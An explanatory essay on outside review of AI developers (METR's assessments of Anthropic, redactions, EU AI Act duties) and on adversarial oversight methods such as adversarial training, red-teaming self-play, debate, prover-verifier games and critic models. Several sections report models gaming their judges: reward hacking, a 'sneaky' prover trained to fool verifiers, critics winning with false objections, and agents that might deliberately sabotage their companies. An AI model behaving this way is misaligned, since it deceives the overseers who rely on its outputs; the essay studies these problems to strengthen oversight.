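Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative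 than "less than two".

Anthropic's sentence could be true and still mislead. If an estimate of 1.97 is equally likely to be too high or too low, the true figure has nearly an even chance of exceeding two. Anthropic had a reason to think the chance was lower, but readers of the public version couldn't have known the estimate was so close to two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current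 models. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review influenced Anthropic's conclusion.

### Who controls publication

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice about redactions. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

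Redactions had mattered less in an earlier case, METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The published report left out some details of a safety checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. Sato, a member of METR's staff, wrote that none of these omissions affected the report's conclusions or tone.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm within those companies. The companies removed nothing from the report that was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* adds that METR could test internal models and read their reasoning.

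The subject of a review probably explains much of the difference. Rivals gain little from learning how a company's agents might misbehave, but could gain a lot from learning what speeds up its research. If so, outside reviews of how quickly AI is advancing will be the hardest to check.

On 15 October 2026, while METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish their evidence and reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and office space.

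In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, the safety lab Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares the terms.

| Arrangement | What reviewers can see | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Approves the release of non-public evidence, but has no editorial control |
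| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did and whether it mattered |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | Can require some redactions, but has no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors, announced November 2026 | Material within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays; assessors publish independently |

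The lack of a developer veto is valuable because a developer could use one to suppress bad reviews, and the public would see only the good ones. Boero (2026) made the lack of a veto the main point of his report on the METR team, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Redaction is less harmful, because readers at least learn the verdict. But if a developer removes most of the evidence, readers have to trust the reviewer's judgment, much as they would otherwise have to trust the developer's. Delays can matter too, since a warning about a model is less useful once the model has been on sale for months.

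On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not provide it, because the redacted material could speed up other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

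In a second letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason to withhold something from the public isn't necessarily a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. He has a point, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns what rivals might learn. Confidential copies can leak, but Anthropic already accepts some of that risk by letting METR read the material.

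Every reviewer with deep access is another place from which a developer's secrets could leak, so developers have a legitimate reason to limit how many they admit. In August 2026, the reviewer METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Are admitted reviewers independent?

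Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

Gyges also questions METR's independence and size. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a form of payment. Part of its funding came through a research programme backed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

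Some of these points are stronger than others. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could presumably manage without free tokens. A small team can do useful work if it chooses its questions well, as the study of research speed shows. But personal ties and a shared pool of funders could influence reviewers without their noticing, which is why accountants and judges follow strict rules about conflicts of interest.

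METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It publicly rejected the argument in Anthropic's February report and later criticised a sentence in the August report. Gyges wrote in September, before the second review. But published criticism doesn't show what a reviewer chose not to criticise, and both reviews left Anthropic free to continue as before.

Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is the more serious problem. A reviewer who wants to return next year has a reason to avoid giving offence, even if nobody mentions it. By the standards of the banking guidance, METR is clearly competent, but its incentives are mixed and its only real influence comes from publishing. METR has never claimed the authority of an auditor. Sato described METR's GPT-5 report as "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

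The usual reply is that outsiders with no access would see too little. In the August report, for example, the figures that made "not yet by a factor of 2" look misleading were only in the private version, so an outside critic could not have found them, however independent. The team that failed in Marks and colleagues' exercise had roughly the access of an ordinary customer. A reviewer with mixed incentives who can read the private report is more likely to catch such an omission than one with perfect incentives who can't.

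Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for "auditing". Financial auditors check a company's accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards.

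Cotra's argument makes the heavy redactions in METR's study look more serious. METR used judgment to combine ambiguous evidence, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, whereas readers could have accepted the result of a standard test without seeing every number. Developers could reduce the problem by letting several reviewers with different funders examine the same evidence separately, since agreement among them would be stronger evidence than a single team's verdict.

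### Legal duties in the European Union

A law can prevent a developer from refusing testing. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised, up-to-date methods. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

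This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 55 doesn't require an outside tester, so a developer can meet the duty with its own red team.

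The Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 goes further. It is voluntary and gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to evaluate their models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too. They also agree to include the outsiders' reports in what they send to the Commission's AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A regulator might then see evidence that the public can't, which is roughly what Byrne wants for his committee.

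The code exempts developers from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when a developer's model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer starts looking early and can't find anyone suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption could matter a good deal, because few organisations have METR's expertise and METR is small.

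## Scrutiny built into training, from 2014

Outside reviewers usually see a model only when it is nearly finished. An adversarial program used during training can respond to every version of the model and to millions of its outputs. Researchers have built such programs since 2014, first for image generators and later for classifiers and language models. Their value depends on whether they can detect the model's errors and keep finding new ones as it improves.

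### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014. One network, the generator $G$, turns random numbers $z$ into, say, images. The other, the discriminator $D$, gives each real or generated image a probability of being real. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) writes the game as

$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

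The discriminator is trained to give high probabilities to real images and low ones to generated images, while the generator is trained to make images that the discriminator gives high probabilities.

The discriminator does the same task as a train–test classifier, with real and generated images in place of test and training rows, and the optimal version of each has the same formula. A contestant uses the classifier's output to decide what to do next, whereas in this game the discriminator's output trains the generator, which follows the discriminator's gradient towards images that are harder to tell from real ones.

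Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game reaches its optimum exactly when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. The discriminator then gives every image a probability of one half, much as a train–test classifier has an AUC of 0.5 when the two sets are alike. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the game converges to this point if each player can directly adjust its output for every input. Real networks can only adjust parameters that affect the outputs for many inputs at once, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for convergence then fail.

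Training can also stall at the start, when the discriminator easily rejects the generator's crude first images. If it gives an image a 0.01 probability of being real, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the discriminator's raw score has a magnitude of only 0.01, so the generator learns very little. The slope of $\log D$ at the same point is 0.99, so developers often train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

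The discriminator can keep finding new faults because it keeps learning as the generator improves. But the generator learns to correct only the differences that the discriminator detects. If the discriminator's output doesn't depend on the number of fingers on a hand, nothing in training pushes the generator to draw five. A probability of one half may mean that the images are excellent or that the discriminator is poor, and finding out which requires a better classifier that wasn't part of the training.

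### Training on attacked images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a gradient attack as the opponent. Their method, adversarial training, looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

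Here $D$ is again the distribution of the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training, so the two alternate:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with repeated gradient steps, starting from a random point nearby.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. Take the next batch, and attack the updated network.

On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255 and trained the network against attacks of seven gradient steps. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network trained normally. Its accuracy was 56.1% against attacks of one gradient step, 50.0% against seven and 45.8% against twenty. On handwritten digits, the method achieved 98.8% accuracy on clean images and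 89.3% against the strongest attack, although each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This training can be nearly useless if the attack used in it is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images altered in one large step, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of images but had no resistance to attacks that used repeated steps. Training on strong attacks caused a different problem for small networks, some of which put every image in the same class.

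To see how close their attack came to the maximum loss, the team started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. This makes it likely that other gradient attacks would do little better, but it doesn't rule out a rare change to an image that would raise the loss much further and that gradients don't lead to.

Later networks improved. The CIFAR-10 results in *RobustBench* (2020), which run to June 2021, include a 2018 network that scored 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% on images with small adversarial changes. A network from October 2020, which had extra training data, scored 91.10% and 65.87%, so it still misclassified about a third of the altered images.

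This opponent finds new failures for as long as training continues, but only within $\Delta$. Accuracy on the digits fell sharply once the changes were slightly larger than 0.3. Text has no equally natural limit on an attacker's changes, so developers of language models have mostly trained on collections of known attacks. Several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were of this kind.

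### People as the opponent

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, a nonprofit, used human attackers to train a text classifier. A language model was given three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers chose injury because ordinary people can recognise it but it is hard to define in a program.

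After training on stories from a fan fiction website, the classifier went through three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still rated as safe. In the third, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

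The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44.

Adversarial training made no visible difference to ordinary failures. In a fresh sample of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. They missed so few mainly because the threshold was very strict, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. The test could hardly have detected an improvement, since halving the true miss rate would have reduced the expected number of misses only from two to one.

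Four months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the original announcement had been too positive. Using the tool, a researcher took about 40 minutes to get the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The contractors' instructions rewarded low scores rather than serious injuries, so most of their examples were borderline cases and did little to teach the classifier about the worst failures.

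Redwood Research also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the researchers updated the classifier only once during the third round. People can think of failures that gradient-based search would miss, but the contractors had little reason to look for new ones while their old tricks still worked. More frequent updates would have forced them to do so by making those tricks fail.

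### Attackers and defenders that learn together

A program can update both the attacker and the defender much more often. The attacking model that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 got stuck on the word "invisible" partly because the chatbot it faced never changed. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) instead trains the two together. The attacker revises prompts to draw harmful replies, and every improvement in the defender changes which revisions earn a reward.

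The researchers compared joint training with training each side alone. A defender trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful replies to them, but it did poorly on benchmarks it had not trained for. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept succeeding, but partly by changing the task, as the share of its revisions that stayed faithful to the original prompt fell to about 60%. When both sides trained together, the defender did worse at first, then improved steadily and ended up more robust than the one trained alone.

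The defender can also resist attacks by refusing too many requests. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored only 52.8% and 47.0% for compliance in a check for excessive refusals. The scores rose to 93.6% and 80.6% when the models could reason privately before answering.

Both players still depend on whatever decides whether a reply is harmful. If it overlooks some kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for seeking that harm, and the defender never learns to avoid it.

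### Debate

Deciding whether a reply is harmful or correct is harder when the model knows more than its judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models by having them argue in front of a human. Each model states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The human rewards the model that gave the most true and useful information, and the models learn from these verdicts. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate.

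The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues supported it with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. They replaced the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the question $q$. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single model can show it evidence to check, it can answer those in NP. With two opposing models, Alice and Bob, the answer is yes if

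$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her side. If the number of turns can grow polynomially, debates with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

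For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge needs only some addition and this one simple test to reject Alice's claim. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false number to point to.

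The theorem says what perfect players could achieve. For debate to work with real models and people, several things have to be true:

- The judge can correctly decide the last small point in dispute.
- The debaters are about equally strong, since a much stronger liar may tell lies that its opponent can't refute.
- They compete and don't cooperate to deceive the judge.
- The honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and explain it within the limit.
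- Training gets close to perfect play and stays there.

Irving and colleagues discussed most of these risks themselves. For instance, both models might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, so one could start lying again and win for a while.

They also tried a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, a classifier that could see only six pixels of each image, was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to announce in advance. The honest program won for 88.9% of images, even though it had to beat all nine possible false digits. It won for 74.4% when the liar did not have to announce its digit in advance. The pixels were always genuine, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones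 to show.

Theorists have since tried to reduce the work the honest debater must do. In the prime-counting example, Alice needs to know the true count for huge ranges, which takes far more work than the judge does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

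A harder problem arose in debates between people. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how debaters with the wrong answer could build arguments so long and complicated that their opponents had no short rebuttal. The opponent may be sure that the argument contains an error but unable to say where. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another protocol in 2025 to reduce this problem.

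### Experiments with weaker judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science fiction stories. Two debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Over three rounds, one debater argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations.

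The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can question the model.

| What the judge had | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

When the researchers generated several arguments and used the most persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In debates, the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without the checked quotations, the dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

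Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate outperformed consultancy throughout. It clearly outperformed letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and even then it did not help the weakest judge. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters and the judge had the same information, the benefit was small or absent. Giving the judge the article worked better than any debate about it. This suggests that much of the improvement in Khan and colleagues' experiment came from passing information to the judge, which is a smaller achievement than helping a judge follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

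The most encouraging result came when the models chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides of the debates. The share of people who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no real difference. Those percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. In a group that size, chance alone would vary the result by about five points, so debate improved people's judgment, but not to a level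 clearly better than a coin toss.

Models had less to gain from debate because they already knew more. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges, because theoretical work from 2026 suggests that a varied jury could limit the harm from one judge's consistent errors. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no kind of panel significantly helped the models.

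*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could outweigh evidence. In the study, 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used longer arguments, professional jargon, faulty logic or an early framing of the case that it kept returning to. These techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

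The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in some ways. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches, so the opponent could never point out the jargon or bad logic, as a trained opponent would have every reason to do. The researchers also kept only manipulations that swayed at least one model judge. But the danger may also be greater than the experiment suggests, because a model that trains for thousands of steps could find better tricks than the four in the study.

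*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, in conversations with a single model, true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own view. Debate is meant for questions on which people are unsure, so the opponent has to give true claims the advantage they lack on their own.

### Provers, critics and debaters in training

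The experiments with judges mostly used finished models and instructed them to argue. Training is a harder test, because a model rewarded for convincing a judge will also discover the judge's weaknesses. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that models could easily learn to exploit language models that judged mathematics without special training. The answers that fooled these judges were ordinary wrong solutions.

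One remedy is to train the judge as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that it would accept. Over repeated rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

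People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which suggests that what is clear to a small model is often clear to a person. They got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model skilled at deception, which the developer must take care not to release. Training the verifier also requires knowing which solutions are correct, so the method can't be used directly on questions that nobody can answer.

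Trained critics give the judge written objections instead of a verdict. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Contractors deliberately inserted bugs and described them, so the researchers knew what the critic should find. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. A critic trained this way may be best at finding the kinds of bugs that people think to insert.

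In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic without an answer key. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to mathematics problems and the same model criticised them. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training, judged the solutions. It voted eight times on each one. If six votes accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

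Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with no answer key can't tell when a model is at its best, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

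In early trials, the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also ruled out some objections that need more space. Wells and colleagues ran similar training in 2026 and found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with false objections. Kenton and colleagues think the difference may come from the easier problems in that experiment, which the model could mostly solve from the start. Researchers can check whether a successful critic is right in mathematics, but they would find this much harder on a question with no known answer.

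Models may also become too strong for their judges to supervise reliably. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments with four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but the success rate fell in all four games as the supervised model became stronger.

Using one model for both roles, as Kenton and colleagues did, is the easiest way to get evenly matched opponents, but it gives them the same gaps in knowledge. If the model has learned a false theorem, it may use the theorem in a solution and fail to flag it as the critic, and extra rounds of debate won't help. A critic built from a different model might catch the mistake. But a weaker critic could miss harder errors, and a much stronger one might lead the judge to reject correct answers.

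## Reviewers built into the system that produces the answer

A developer can also add a critic to a finished model without any further training. One model answers a question. A reviewer reads the answer and either accepts it or rejects it with a written criticism, and the first model then revises whatever the reviewer rejected. The reviewer may be the same model with new instructions or a different model, and it doesn't know the correct answer either. (Some systems skip the criticism and have a model score several answers and pick the best, as Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, do.)

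A review improves an answer only if the reviewer notices a real error, the first model acts on the criticism, and the new answer is right. A review does harm when the reviewer rejects a correct answer and the first model replaces it with a wrong one. Final accuracy doesn't show how often each of these steps happens, so researchers have begun to count them separately.

### The arithmetic of a second look

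Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models to revise their own answers without any new information. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $h$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Two of Zhang's results show how much the effect of revision depends on the accuracy of the first answers. On school arithmetic, the small model Llama 3.1 8B got only 17.4% of its first answers right. Revision repaired 35% of the wrong answers and spoiled 19% of the correct ones, raising accuracy by 25.5 points. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the larger Llama 3.1 70B got 89% of its first answers right. Revision again repaired 35% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of the correct ones, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because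 there were 349 wrong answers to repair and 2,921 correct ones to spoil.

A model that is right 90% of the time gains from revision only if it repairs wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils correct ones. False rejections therefore do more harm as models improve. In Zhang's trials, revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the passage questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. On the passage questions, stronger instructions to change the answer added more spoiled answers than repaired ones.

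### One hundred olympiad problems

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, changed only the reviewer. The solver, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three reviewers judged the same 100 solutions: the solver itself, a model from another family (gpt-oss-20b), and Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model that can solve almost none of these problems. The solver had one chance to revise each rejected solution.

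| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Repaired | Damaged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 41 (85%) | 18 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| Another family | 27 (56%) | 1 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Weak model | 2 (4%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review caught 14 more errors than the other family's reviewer, but it led to three fewer repairs and to three damaged answers, which together make up the six-point gap in final accuracy. Of the 41 wrong answers that self-review caught, the solver replaced 23 with another wrong answer and left nine unchanged. A reviewer that rejected everything would catch every error, but catching an error helps only if the criticism leads the solver to the right answer. Some of the self-review criticisms were invented. In one, the reviewer misapplied a geometrical theorem to a correct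 solution, and the solver changed its answer from 17 to 7.

Self-review was riskier than the three damaged answers suggest. The reviewer wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, of which the solver kept 15 and changed three to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have been 43%, nine points lower than with no review.

Tanveer presents the experiment as a pilot, and it doesn't prove that the other family's reviewer produces better final accuracy than self-review. The other family's reviewer gained 12 points over no review, which is very unlikely to be chance ($p$ = 0.0005) because every change was an improvement. But self-review's six-point gain could be chance ($p$ = 0.146), and so could the difference between the two reviewers ($p$ = 0.238). The difference in false rejections is much clearer. Self-review rejected 17 correct answers that the other family's reviewer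 accepted, and the reverse never happened.

The experiment covers one solver, one set of problems, one prompt for the reviewers and one round of revision. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A provider's usage limit cut off 16% of the other family's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances, so that reviewer's true detection rate may be above 56%. Because the experiment used only one model for each kind of reviewer, it can't separate the benefit of a different family from the benefit of a model that is better at mathematics.

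Review also requires more computing. Self-review used about three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as no review, and the reviewer from the other model family used about five times as many. The weak reviewer doubled token use and didn't change any answers.

### Criticism that the solver ignores

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often good criticism changes an answer. They compared two arrangements on 4,181 olympiad problems, using gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one, a separate reviewer sent comments to the solver. In the other, three copies of the model discussed a shared answer, and all three had to approve it before submission.

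| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that changed the answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| False alarms that left a correct answer unchanged | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved on the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The separate reviewer gave better warnings, but the solver ignored about two-thirds of the useful ones. Ignoring warnings also protected it from false alarms, much as the solver's tendency to keep its answer did in Tanveer's experiment. On these problems, responding to criticism in the shared discussion helped more than it hurt. When Yang and colleagues required the solver to acknowledge each criticism, useful criticisms changed the answer only 17.5% of the time. The solver could meet that requirement and still submit the same answer.

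These results are also some evidence that a model can usefully review its own work. A single copy solved 57.4% of the problems on its first submission, well below either group of copies. But the groups used an average of 400,000 tokens per problem with the separate reviewer and 616,000 with the shared discussion, compared with 48,000 for the single copy, so some of their advantage may come from the extra computing and not from criticism.

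*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that between 53% and 94% of changed answers were still wrong across 14 combinations of model, task and method. Tanveer's figures are similar, with 26 of 35 changed answers wrong after self-review and 12 of 24 wrong after review by the other family.

Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics problems, 84% of their changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Changing a correct answer to a wrong one does lower accuracy, so a developer needs to count those changes separately.

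### A different model or a better one

Reviewing with a second model should help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with a set of 30 code samples, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song then compared reviews by Claude in a new session with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

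One Claude review found 56 of the planted errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found

$$56 + 64 - 35 = 85$$

errors, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews found only 64 (42.7%). If Claude and GPT-5.4 had found errors independently of each other, they would have had about 24 in common and found about 96 in total. The two models therefore tended to miss the same errors, though less often than two copies of Claude did.

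This doesn't settle whether the gain came from the difference between the models or from the strength of GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete data, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

The best reviewer also seemed to depend on the material. Song used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of reported errors that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real errors that the reviewer reports:

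$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On code, Claude's reviews of its own work scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4's scored 37.2%. On tutorials, Claude's scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4's scored 42.1%. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

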